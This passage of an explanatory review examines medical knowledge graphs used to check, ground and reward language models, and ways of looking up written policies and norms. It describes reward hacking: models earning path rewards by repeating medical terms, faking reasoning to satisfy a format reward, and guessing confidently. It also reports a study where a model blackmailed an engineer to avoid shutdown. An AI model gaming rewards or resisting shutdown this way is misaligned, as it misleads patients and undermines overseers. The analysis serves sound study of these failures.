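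Yi and colleagues tested the loop on 334 questions about 100 research papers on language processing, not on medicine. With only the abstracts as context, GPT-4o-mini answered 14.1% of the questions correctly. The system then built a store of accepted claims from each paper's abstract and introduction, and added to it over three rounds as the model received more sections. With only this store as context, accuracy reached 49.1%, compared with 33.6% with the full paper. Short, relevant claims may well be easier to use than a long paper. But the system seems to have gathered the claims while answering the same questions it was later tested on. If so, the store already contained many of the answers.

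The system was cautious about labelling claims as grounded. Of the 1,741 claims it gave that label, 42 were invented, so the label was correct 97.6% of the time. The system withheld the label from 85.5% of all invented claims.

In the main test, the "expert" was another model, GPT-4.1, which was given the whole paper. Yi and colleagues repeated one round on 15 papers with 15 graduate students as the experts. Accuracy was the same with the students as with the model, but it had risen only from eight correct answers out of 48 to nine, so the test could hardly have shown a difference. On the same 29 claims, the model confirmed 10, rejected 6 and declined to judge 13, while the students confirmed 11, rejected 17 and left 1 open. Nobody had established which of those claims were true, so the students may have been better judges or just more willing to decide.

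GRACE also treats every trusted source as equally reliable. This is a serious limitation in medicine, because an old guideline and the one that replaced it would count equally. Yi and colleagues plan to weight sources by origin, date and the expert's reliability.

### Can models check the knowledge base?

All of these methods assume that the graph is right. Curators can't examine millions of triples by hand, so one option is to have language models do it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) introduces a test called FactCheck, built from 13,530 facts in three existing collections, none of them medical. Two of the collections, YAGO and DBpedia, are human-checked samples from the general knowledge graphs of the same names. The third, FactBench, contains true facts from DBpedia and another graph, Freebase, along with false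 ones made by altering true facts.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged each fact, first from memory and then with passages from a Google search. The table gives the highest F1 score (from 0 to 1) that any model achieved at identifying false facts.

| Collection | Facts | Share true | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 2,800 | 54% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
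| DBpedia | 9,344 | 85% | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| YAGO | 1,386 | 99% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The models did well on FactBench, where almost half the facts are false and the errors are artificial, but badly on the two collections that resemble a real graph. The problem is again that errors are rare. YAGO has only about 14 false facts, so even a checker that found all of them and wrongly rejected just 5% of the true ones would score about 0.29.

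Shami and colleagues attribute the YAGO result to a bias towards calling facts true. Their scores for true facts also point to false alarms. Working from memory, Qwen2.5 scored 0.42 on the true facts in YAGO, which means it failed to confirm nearly three-quarters of them. A curator who deleted every fact it failed to confirm would have removed most of a graph that was 99% correct.

Search helped greatly on FactBench but barely improved error detection on DBpedia. The researchers suspect that DBpedia's 1,092 different relations make good evidence harder to find. The data's age may also matter, because the DBpedia facts date from October 2015 and a recent web page can contradict something that was correct then. A majority vote among the four open models made results steadier but didn't consistently beat the best single model, since the models tended to get the same facts right and wrong. All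 five models are small or date from 2024, so current models would probably do better, though the same arithmetic would still apply to them.

On the available evidence, asking models to fill a graph's gaps is no safer. *Can LLMs Support Medical Knowledge Imputation?* (2025) had four models supply missing links between diseases and the drugs that treat them. Under the prompt whose results best matched an existing medical graph, the lists from the two models that agreed most had an overlap of only 0.32, where 1 means identical lists.

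*ProVe*, a tool for Wikidata, has the narrower task of checking whether the web page that editors cited for a statement supports it. It doesn't judge whether the statement is true. It turns the statement's triple into a sentence, extracts the text of the cited page, picks the five most relevant passages, and classifies each as supporting the sentence, refuting it or doing neither. A final program combines these results into a verdict on the page.

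Turning a triple into a sentence can be hard because the relation's name may be ambiguous. For example, a reader can't tell from (John, child, Paul) who is the parent. The researchers had to choose a different name for the relation in 30% of cases and correct another 8% of the sentences by hand.

ProVe's developers tested it on 416 pairs of statements and references that they had labelled themselves. It was right about 79.4% of the pairs. That accuracy is modest, since approving every pair would have been right 86% of the time in the part of the data used to test two older systems, where 158 references supported the statement and 25 didn't. ProVe did better where the page stated the support in ordinary sentences, with 87.5% accuracy and an F1 of 82.9% averaged over supporting and non-supporting pages. Results were also good where the supporting text wasn't in full sentences. ProVe can't use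 support that appears only in an image, because it reads only text.

The labels also suggest that most of Wikidata's references support its statements, a question FactNet's count left open. Only two of the 416 contradicted the statement outright. The sample covers English pages with plenty of text, in roughly equal numbers from different kinds of website, so it can't give a rate for all of Wikidata. *RQSS* (2024), which scored references in several subsets of Wikidata, found them strong on accuracy and weaker on completeness and verifiability.

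### When the checker learned from the same sources

Using a model to check a graph, and then using the graph to check models, can be circular. Suppose a model has learned from poisoned pages that metformin treats measles. If curators use that model to review a graph containing the same error, it may approve the false triple. The filter will then match the claim to that triple and pass it as supported whenever it appears in a model's answer. The agreement between the model and the graph adds no evidence because both got the claim from the same pages.

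The size of the problem depends on how much the graph's errors overlap with the model's. If each is wrong about 5% of claims for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong about one claim in 400. If they share sources and make the same mistakes, both could be wrong about as many as one in 20.

Shami and colleagues guarded against this by removing search results from the sites that a graph had drawn on, such as Wikipedia in the case of DBpedia. That filter can't remove other sites that copied Wikipedia, or what the models learned from it in training. *ProVe* likewise left out references that only recorded that a statement was imported from Wikipedia or inferred from other Wikidata statements. In GRACE, the risk grows with each round if a model takes the expert's role, because every claim it wrongly accepts becomes evidence for judging the next.

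Builders of medical graphs now use language models both to build the graphs and to check them. *MEDAKA* (2025) describes a graph of drug information that language models built. Another model judged 96.9% of a sample of 3,549 triples correct, a figure that is credible mainly because people also examined the triples and reached similar results. *MedKGent* (2025) describes a graph of almost three million relationships built by model-based agents. Two models and two experts assessed a shared subset of them. Spot checks like these can estimate an overall error rate, but they leave nearly all the triples unchecked by a person.

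Human curation doesn't guarantee a sound graph either. TechSpot notes that PubMed, the main index of medical research, still contains treatments that better evidence has replaced, and people can tamper with openly edited sources such as Wikipedia. But a curator can look at evidence that the model never had, such as a new trial or a publisher's correction. This favours using models to select triples for a person to examine, and letting the person decide whether each is correct. *ProVe* was intended to work this way. One reviewer in its open peer review objected that it had never been tested with curators, so it was unclear whether using the tool took less effort than reading the reference.

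## Using a medical knowledge graph as a training reward

Developers can also use a knowledge graph while training a model. Software scores the model's reasoning by how well it matches the graph, and training makes high-scoring reasoning more likely. If this works, developers can supervise a model on medical questions without paying people to rate its answers.

Such scores usually come from people. Raters choose the better of two answers, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant's weights so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. But raters can't check every medical claim, so they may choose the answer that sounds more fluent or confident, and the assistant learns to sound that way. The people who rated DataGemma's answers, for example, preferred those with added statistics, although many of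 the statistics were wrong. In *RLKGF*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) add that ratings are expensive and raters apply inconsistent standards.

If a question has an answer key, developers can reward correct final answers without using raters, but a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, which analyzes how five models reasoned about 50 difficult hospital cases, makes the same point about accuracy scores in general. In mathematics, researchers have also rewarded models for each correct step. Judging a step in a medical argument takes a doctor, so labels are slow and expensive to collect. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test for models that score medical reasoning step by step, instead used three language models to extract the chains of reasoning. This is cheap, but it can add the models' own mistakes.

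*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) takes the steps from the UMLS, an expert-curated medical graph.

### From a path in the graph to an exam question

The training questions come from a four-step method that Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025) developed for an earlier model in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*.

1. Software picks a starting entry in the graph, favouring entries it has used least, and follows one to three links at random.
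2. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turns the path into a short story about a patient, with one correct answer and three wrong ones.
3. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes out reasoning that follows the path to the answer.
4. Gemini 2.0 Flash and a second model, Qwen 2.5 72B, check that the path supports the answer and the reasoning. Both have to approve.

One of the paper's examples uses the path (ethinylestradiol, is a risk factor of, cerebrovascular accident), (cerebrovascular accident, maybe causes, gliosis). Ethinylestradiol is a hormone in contraceptive pills, a cerebrovascular accident is a stroke, and gliosis is scarring by the brain's support cells. In the question, a woman with migraines has taken such a pill for ten years, and a scan shows small abnormal areas in her brain. The reader must pick the most likely process from four options, and the correct answer is "reactive gliosis".

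Kansal and Jha generated 24,660 questions this way. They first fine-tuned Qwen3 14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, to imitate the written reasoning for 19,660 of them. They then trained it on the remaining 5,000 using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each question, two in this case, and training moves it towards the one with the higher reward.

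The fine-tuning stage was necessary. In trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning alone reached 70.2% at best, slightly less than the 70.9% from fine-tuning alone. Without fine-tuning, rewarding both the path and the answer did worse than rewarding the answer alone, whatever the amount of training data.

### How the reward is calculated

The reward has a part for the reasoning and a part for the answer. The part for the reasoning depends on *coverage*, the share of the words in the path's entity names that appear anywhere in the model's reasoning:

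coverage = matching tokens / all tokens in the path's entity names

path reward = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two tokens match, 1.5) × repetition penalty

total reward = path reward + 0.1 if the answer is right, or − 1 if it is wrong

The repetition penalty is a factor that lowers the path reward when the model repeats itself. If each word is one token, the path in the example has four: "ethinylestradiol", "cerebrovascular", "accident" and "gliosis". With no penalty for repetition, the rewards are:

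| Path tokens in the reasoning | Path reward | Total, right answer | Total, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| "Ethinylestradiol" and "gliosis" only | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| None | 0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |

When two answers have the same reasoning, the right one always earns 1.1 more than the wrong one. But a wrong answer that names every entity scores 0.5, while a right answer that names none scores 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher than this right one as soon as its reasoning contains more than two-thirds of the path's tokens. Standard GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so in a group of two answers only their order matters, not the size of the gap. If the model wrote these two answers, training would move it towards the wrong one.

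This case is probably rare, because a model that discusses the question and its options will usually name some of the entities. But this also means a model can be rewarded for just repeating them. In the example, the question mentions ethinylestradiol and one of the options mentions gliosis, so a model can earn 0.9 of the possible 1.5 by repeating both, without mentioning the stroke that connects them.

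The reward also doesn't depend on how the entities are related. "Gliosis causes cerebrovascular accidents, and ethinylestradiol prevents them" is false, but it gets the full 1.5. "The pill may have caused small strokes that scarred the brain" follows the path correctly but gets nothing because it uses everyday words. In Kansal and Jha's outline of the algorithm, the software extracts triples from the reasoning and verifies them, which would catch the false sentence. Their formula doesn't include this step, and on the project page for *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* they confirm that "we just compare tokens".

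In *reward hacking*, a model raises its reward without doing what the developers wanted. Kansal and Jha saw this with another reward they tried, which gave points for length, numbered lists and words such as "first" and "therefore". The model learned to produce text that looked like reasoning. To make the path reward harder to exploit, they capped it and added the repetition penalty, but neither measure stops a model from listing likely medical terms.

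A reward can check relations as well as names. *Lung-R1* (2026) describes a model for lung disease whose reward gives a weight of 0.50 to the diagnosis, 0.25 to whether a graph supports the claims in the reasoning, and 0.25 to whether the relations are consistent and run in the right direction. This reward would penalise the false sentence about gliosis. But it shares a problem with the filters that match triples, because a true claim that is missing from the graph lowers the score. And if each part runs from 0 to 1, a wrong diagnosis with perfect reasoning scores 0.5, the same as a right diagnosis whose reasoning scores zero.

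### What the training achieved

Kansal and Jha tested the finished model on ICD-Bench, a set of 3,675 questions that Dedhia and colleagues had generated from the same graph. The model answered 83.62% correctly, compared with 75.95% for a version fine-tuned on all 24,660 questions without reinforcement learning.

The gain was larger on questions from longer paths. Training included paths of up to three hops, while the test included paths of up to five. Reinforcement learning added 7.5 percentage points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions. The test had only 225 five-hop questions, so 11.1 points is 25 more correct answers.

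Dedhia and colleagues had also sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, Qwen3 14B scored 19.94% before fine-tuning, 48.93% after fine-tuning and 56.75% after reinforcement learning. With a majority vote over 16 attempts, it beat Dedhia and colleagues' earlier 32-billion-weight model by 9.4 points on this level but lost by 2.5 points on the easiest.

Kansal and Jha also report that their model beat two much larger general-purpose models from late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The larger models' accuracy levelled off or fell as the paths got longer, while the small model had its best result, 89.33%, on five-hop questions. However, only the small model had been trained on thousands of questions from the same graph, in the same format and by the same writer. The comparison therefore shows that specialised training can make up for size on a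 specialised test, but not that the small model is better at medical reasoning in general.

The reward for following the path may not deserve much of the credit either. Kansal and Jha compared several rewards on the 8-billion-weight model after fine-tuning:

| Reward | Accuracy on ICD-Bench |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 70.86% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Answer only: 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 79.46% |
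| Answer only, with the penalty for wrong answers | 79.54% |
| Path and answer: 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 68.03% |
| Path and answer, with the penalty | 82.20% |

Rewarding the model for matching an ordinary answer key accounts for 8.7 points of the 11.3-point improvement, and adding the path reward contributes another 2.7. The path reward does almost as well by itself, which Kansal and Jha take as evidence that the graph can supervise a model without an answer key. But the path normally leads to the answer, so a model rewarded for naming the entities on the path is also learning which answer to pick.

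Even the 2.7 points are uncertain, because the two rewards that combine path and answer are nearly the same but gave results 14 points apart. GRPO compares each answer only with others to the same question, so subtracting a fixed amount from every reward changes nothing. The gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer does matter, but it is 1 point without the penalty and 1.1 points with it. When Kansal and Jha rewarded only the answer, the versions with and without the penalty gave almost identical results, as expected. Such a small change in the formula is unlikely to explain the 14-point difference when the path reward was added. Results may vary a lot from run to run, or some other setting may have differed. Readers can't tell because Kansal and Jha give a single figure for each reward.

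Fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, while reinforcement learning adjusted all the model's weights. When Kansal and Jha restricted reinforcement learning to the added weights, the 8-billion-weight model scored 66.75%, less than after fine-tuning alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adjusting more weights. Fine-tuning all the weights would have been a useful comparison.

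### Practice and test questions from one graph

Kansal and Jha interpret the results on long paths as evidence that the model learned to combine facts in general. This interpretation has some support, because the model can't have done well simply by memorising whole paths. Only 1% of the test questions contain a chain of three triples that also occurs in a training question, and accuracy on those was 78.4%, compared with 82.0% on questions that share no triples with training.

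But the number of hops is a poor measure of how much reasoning a question needs. If each hop added a reasoning step, accuracy should fall as paths get longer, yet the small model did best on the longest paths. Dedhia and colleagues excluded paths of more than three hops from their training data because such paths often run through weak or meaningless relations. In the test, they included the longer paths they considered meaningful.

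One of Kansal and Jha's examples suggests that some weak paths got through. A 17-year-old on chemotherapy for Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, is struggling to eat, and the doctors are considering a drug to build muscle. The five-hop path runs from the sarcoma through brain tumours, another cancer drug and pregnancy to oxandrolone, an anabolic steroid. The correct answer is that the patient would need contraception, which requires only the fact that some anabolic steroids can harm a foetus. The model chose this answer without mentioning brain tumours or the other cancer drug. It also stated that a 17-year-old is "not yet of childbearing age", an error that neither the path reward nor the answer key would detect.

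The difficulty levels have a similar problem. Dedhia and colleagues rated a question as hard if QwQ-32B, the open model they started from, got it wrong in most of 16 attempts. Some of those questions are probably hard, but questions with a wrong or debatable answer key would also end up in the top level. Qwen3 scored 19.94% on that level, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it often chose the same wrong option, or one better than the answer in the key. If the language model that wrote the questions makes the same kinds of mistake throughout, training on its questions would teach a model those mistakes and raise its score. A review of the hardest questions by doctors would show how many have wrong or debatable answer keys.

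Tests from other sources avoid these problems, but Kansal and Jha report results only for ICD-Bench. Dedhia and colleagues did run outside tests on their earlier model, which they fine-tuned on 24,000 questions from the graph without reinforcement learning. On ICD-Bench, it led the open models by 10 to 20 points. On MedQA, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.7%. Its accuracy rose by 5 points on a test about research papers, by 1.8 on another set of exam questions, and by 0.2 on a third. Training on the graph taught the model to answer questions from the graph, but much less of that ability carried over to other medical questions.

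Work outside medicine also gives reason to doubt that reinforcement learning teaches models to build longer chains. Ma and Anand tested this with puzzles built from a library of 119 basic programming operations. They concluded that the fine-tuning examples limit how many steps a model can combine, and that reinforcement learning makes the model more reliable within that limit. Their puzzles are very different from medical questions, but solving them requires every step, which is not true of a knowledge-graph path through brain tumours.

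### Rewarding the diagnosis and judging the path

Yan and colleagues use the graph to score the diagnosis itself, which avoids the problem of counting names. Their graph contains triples such as (pneumonia, causes, fever). A random walk starts from a patient's symptoms and follows links, sometimes jumping back to the start. Diseases that the walk reaches often get a high score. A small neural network adds a second score for how closely the disease and the symptoms are related in the graph. The model's reward for naming a disease is the combined score.

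They compared this with rewards based on the preferences of a judge model, GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, the best of their small models, on four sets of Chinese medical cases. The last row shows a program that picks the disease with the highest score, without using a language model.

| | GMD (12 diseases) | DXY (5 diseases) | MZ (4 diseases) | MED-D (20 diseases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
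| Before training | 63.6% | 45.3% | 37.9% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini's preferences as reward | 67.2% | 65.4% | 54.7% | 36.0% |
| Graph score as reward | 71.1% | 73.1% | 62.7% | 38.0% |
| Highest graph score, no language model | 79.1% | 82.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% |

Models trained with the graph did better than those trained with GPT-4o-mini on all four sets. But the simple program beat every model that learned from its scores, and on MED-D it was right more than twice as often. For a developer with a graph this good, letting the model query it when answering makes more sense. Training might still be worthwhile if the model learned something it could use where the graph doesn't help. Yan and colleagues found some sign of this when they trained the model on GMD and tested it on DXY. It scored 61.2%, compared with 45.3% before training and 36.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on GMD. However, both sets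 involve naming a disease from a list of symptoms, so the model had to generalize only a little.

The main graph also had an advantage because it was built to cover the diseases and symptoms in the test cases. With a general medical graph that had about 53% of the relevant links, accuracy on DXY was 52.4%. Accuracy was 25% for children's diarrhoea, where the graph had a third of the links. A reward from an incomplete graph penalises correct diagnoses, and a developer who doesn't know where the gaps are can't correct for them.

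A model can also learn to judge paths instead of having software score them. Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues tried this in *Brittleness and Promise* (2025) because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Using notes on intensive-care patients, they searched the UMLS for paths of up to two hops from the findings in each note, and labelled a path valid if it ended at one of the patient's diagnoses. They trained three small open models to pick the valid path from ten candidates.

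With reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 19 to 85 on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the correct path. But its score for writing the patient's diagnoses fell to 13, from 21 before any training. Gemma-7B reached 84 on the paths and stayed at about 22 on the diagnoses. On MedQA's diagnosis questions, the best version of each model gained 1 to 13 points. The two models that started out weakest gained the most, so their gains may reflect practice at answering in the right format as much as medical knowledge.

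The labels may be part of the problem. One path labeled valid connects raised potassium to "K excess" through a list of terms for chronic kidney disease. These two terms mean nearly the same thing, and a shared list doesn't explain a diagnosis. The scoring was also strict about names, so a model lost points for writing "hyperkalemia", the usual medical term, instead of "K excess".

Kansal and Jha attribute the poor transfer to a lack of training questions that build from short paths to long ones, and write that their method overcomes it. They haven't shown this, because they tested their models on questions from the graph, while Khatwani and colleagues tested theirs on patient notes and independent exam questions.

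### Training for factuality with Wikipedia

Researchers have used Wikipedia in a similar way for general knowledge. In 2023, Tian and colleagues had a model write several answers to the same question, scored each answer by how many of its claims Wikipedia supported, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. They also tried scoring answers by the model's own confidence, but this was a less reliable measure of truth than checking a reference text.

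More recent work tries to take account of what the model already knows. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, ask a model each training question six times. If at least one answer is right, they count the model as having the knowledge. If all six answers mean the same thing, they count it as honest. The reward is

reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, plus a bonus or penalty between −2 and +2 for the model's state

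A separate model later reads three passages retrieved from Wikipedia and corrects the draft answer. With Llama3-8B, the full system correctly answered 74.3% of the questions counted as known. When unknown questions were included, it answered correctly or properly declined to answer in 45.7% of cases.

The definition of honesty is odd because a model that gives the same false answer six times counts as honest but lacking knowledge. Repeating a falsehood is consistent, but an honest speaker who doesn't know the answer would admit it. The bonus also depends on the question, not on the model's answer, so under the formula it can't make "I don't know" score better than a guess at the same question.

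In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) try to make models more honest by choosing their training text. They argue that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to make confident claims beyond its knowledge. They tested two remedies on Qwen3 4B. In the first, the model wrote its own training answers, and they kept only the claims that Wikipedia supported. In the second, they started from human-written answers and kept only the claims the model could recall when asked in several different ways.

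They then asked the model for biographies of 500 people. After ordinary fine-tuning, evidence supported 36% of the model's claims. The Wikipedia check raised this to 42%, and the recall check to 56%. But with the recall check, the model declined to write 252 of the biographies, compared with four after ordinary fine-tuning, and the number of supported claims fell by about half.

This suggests a risk in training on a medical graph. Even a true, well-curated triple can be new to the model, and training on thousands of exam questions built from such triples may teach the model to sound confident about obscure diseases in general. Kansal and Jha didn't test whether their model produces more false claims in free-form text, or whether it expresses uncertainty when it lacks the relevant information.

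### Honesty and the limits of the reward

Their reward gives the model no reason to admit uncertainty. Any response other than the correct option costs 1 point, including "I don't know". A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its average score is

0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.725

Guessing therefore always scores higher than declining to answer, and the path reward adds more points for surrounding the guess with relevant terms. This does no harm in a multiple-choice exam, but a patient who asks an open question could get a confident guess in fluent medical language. Human ratings can encourage the same fault. Developers could reduce it by scoring "I don't know" between right and wrong answers, and by including questions that the graph can't answer.

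The graph can also teach a model outdated answers. If a new trial shows that a standard treatment doesn't work and the graph still recommends it, the reward penalizes the model for correctly reasoning its way to the better treatment. As with any fact trained into the weights, the error stays in the model even after someone corrects the triple.

The reward doesn't measure other parts of good medical advice. A model could earn the maximum reward and still recommend a treatment the patient has refused, leave out a warning that isn't on the path, or reveal something the patient told a doctor in confidence. A graph of diseases and drugs has no triples about consent or privacy. Hospitals and professional bodies set those standards in written rules, and a model has to get them from those documents.

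## Looking up written rules and past cases at answer time

Software can fetch a hospital's privacy policy for a model in the same way that it fetches a fact. It is harder to predict how the model will use the policy, because the policy contains *norms*, which are statements of what people should or may do. Norms differ from facts in that two norms can be in force and still contradict each other, and a norm that applies in one city may not apply in the next.

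### A store of laws and moral rules

*Align on the Fly* (2023) describes an early attempt to align models by looking up written rules. The researchers collected 957,778 rules in a database outside the model. All but 4,031 were Chinese laws and regulations. The rest were moral rules from middle-school textbooks, 57 sets of company and association guidelines, and a collection of everyday norms.

One test question concerns a school bus that broke down in Guangzhou, in Guangdong province. The operator replaced it with a vehicle that had no school bus plate, the official permit for carrying pupils, and used the broken bus's plate on the replacement. The model is asked whether this was legal. A program first finds the province in the question and limits the search to national laws and those of Guangdong. As in ordinary RAG, the model then receives the closest rules along with the question and four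 possible answers.

Article 11 of the city's regulations lets an operator who has notified the traffic police use a replacement vehicle for the day, but the replacement needs its own plate. Article 12 bans vehicles without one. The correct answer is therefore that the operator broke the law.

Suppose Guangzhou amended both articles to let any vehicle serve for a day once the operator had notified the police. One of the wrong options is exactly this rule, and it would become the right answer as soon as somebody updated the database. If the city amended Article 11 but not Article 12, the model would receive both a permission and a ban.

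The researchers tested the system with 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy and the number of models that improved.

| Questions | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with retrieved rules | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| National judicial exam | 57.2% | 62.3% | 13 of 15 |
| Laws outside the exam | 84.4% | 94.7% | 15 of 15 |
| Textbook morality | 84.6% | 86.4% | 9 of 15 |
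| Everyday social norms | 56.1% | 56.6% | 13 of 15 |
| Professional ethics | 96.6% | 97.7% | 15 of 15 |

GPT-4 improved most on laws outside the exam, such as the school bus regulations. Few training texts discuss such laws, while many discuss general principles like helping others. But GPT-4 wrote the questions about these laws from rules in the database, so the database always contained the answer. On everyday norms, GPT-4 had a lot of room to improve but gained almost nothing, perhaps because 1,000 stored examples can't cover the range of social situations.

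None of the five tests changed a stored rule to see whether the answers changed too, as Lewis and colleagues did with old copies of Wikipedia. This is a notable gap because easy updating was the method's main attraction. The tests also measure only whether a model can identify what a rule permits, so they don't show whether it would refuse to help the bus operator.

### Reading a policy at the moment of judgement

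In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights that judge content instead of chatting with users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model receives a developer's policy and a piece of content, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could supply a policy on posts about cheating, for example. The system needs no search step because the developer provides the whole policy.

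An ordinary safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without seeing the policy itself, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI first built the alternative, a model that reads the policy at answer time, as an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the model by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The company can now change its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier.

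In OpenAI's internal test, a model had to judge each text under several policies at once and got credit only if every verdict was right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results:

| Model | All verdicts right |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger model | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller model | 43.6% |
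| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
| The larger model before its policy training | 32.5% |

The scoring makes these models look worse than they are. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would score only about 48% if its errors were independent. On two public sets of moderation examples, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had F1 scores between 79% and 83%.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons through a written policy, and that this reasoning takes a lot of time and computing power. In some of its launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power. The company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that needs a closer look. It also warns that the model's written reasoning can include invented policy language, so developers can't treat it as an accurate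 record of how the model applied the policy.

Real policies contain exceptions, which cause far more trouble than simple rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. In one, a user under pressure from an editor is gathering a named person's social-media posts. A basic rule requires the chatbot to say that its guidance isn't legal advice. An exception for urgent deadlines waives that rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop until a lawyer has approved the work.

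The model under test had to list every rule the chatbot had broken, and the table shows how often its list was exactly right. For the hardest policies, the researchers rewrote the rules in terms of an invented framework, so that models couldn't rely on safety information from their training.

| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
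| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (larger), whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (larger), one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The bottom row shows that gpt-oss-safeguard can apply an exception if software first gathers the rules that affect each other. Without this help, it almost never gets the whole list right. GPT-5.5 often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match, and missed other details that ruled the exception out.

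Errors in the answer key may affect these figures. Language models wrote the policies and settled the labels by majority vote, and experts agreed with slightly more than 90% of the labels they checked in a sample. When a policy has 16 to 33 rules, a few wrong labels would make a perfect list impossible. Newer models will probably score higher, and more reasoning helped GPT-5.5 considerably on the harder policies.

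### Training the text into the model

Developers more often train norms into the weights. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document of about 28,000 words on how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) lists three uses for the Model Spec: guiding the people who rate answers, supplying test questions, and serving as teaching material in *deliberative alignment*, a method in which OpenAI trains models to reason about the written rules before they answer. OpenAI reports that this method makes its reasoning models safer in several respects than earlier models without such reasoning.

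Anthropic relies less on rules and also tries to cultivate good judgement, because situations often arise that rules don't cover. The company's document *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder for a manipulative user to get around.

A developer can revise a looked-up policy in minutes, and the change takes effect with the next request. If the model was instead trained on the policy, a revision requires another round of training, and models already in use keep the old version. Guo and Wolfe, who measure compliance with the Model Spec at OpenAI, expect older models to score somewhat lower, partly because the spec has changed since those models were trained.

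Training has the advantage in coverage, because a lookup can supply only what somebody has written and the software finds, while a trained model may extend a principle to new cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this with fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The constitution doesn't directly mention such a situation. After training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, an experimental model blackmailed the engineer in 19% of runs, compared with 65% before.

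Reliability is harder to compare because researchers have tested lookup and training on different tasks. Lookup is at least easier to test, because researchers can remove one rule and ask the same question again, which they can't do once a constitution has been trained into a model's weights. OpenAI uses both approaches, training its policies into its main models and then having Safety Reasoner check some of their output.

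### Crowds, precedents and deliberation

Legislatures and companies wrote most of the rules in *Align on the Fly*, while three other projects gathered norms from larger groups of people.

The largest is the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). It combines four existing datasets in which crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks, had labelled actions, short stories and biased remarks. The paper uses these labels unchanged to train Delphi, a model that makes moral judgements about situations described in a sentence or so. Delphi shows that training on such a collection can produce a working moral judge, but it doesn't look anything up when it answers, so a user can't find out which of the collected judgements influenced its answer.

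A store of precedents contains individual cases. *Case Repositories* (Kevin Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for building one and tries it on legal advice.

1. They collected 33 questions that people might ask an AI system, many from a legal forum on Reddit. One came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data.
2. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kind of response suited each question: a refusal, general advice, specific advice, a follow-up question or a content warning. They also named the details that mattered. For the game company, these included whether any users were children and which states it operated in.
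3. GPT-4 wrote new versions of each question by varying one detail at a time.
4. Crowdworkers would rate how appropriate and how harmful each response was on a scale from 1 to 5, and fix unclear questions.

The workshops produced a list of relevant details for each question, which a written rule often lacks. The researchers were still working out how many ratings a case needs, and only discussed how a model might use the collection. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes how to use such a collection. Software finds past cases that may be relevant, a person or a language model selects the ones that are, and the decision in the new case follows from them.

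The third project, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), tries to record how people rank values. Participants describe values that matter to them in a given situation, and each value goes on a card. When they consider one card wiser than another for that situation, a *moral graph* links the two. Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether to report a friend for cheating. One card might describe loyalty, and another helping the friend to become honest. If participants consider the second wiser, the graph stores (reporting a friend, loyalty, helping the friend become honest).

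Each link resembles a triple but records a judgement that holds only in the stated situation. The main result is the graph, which people can inspect and dispute link by link. The graph may not yield a single best value, because a group can rank A below B, B below C, and C below A even if every member is consistent. The developer therefore still needs a rule for breaking such loops.

### Conflicts, local norms and dissent

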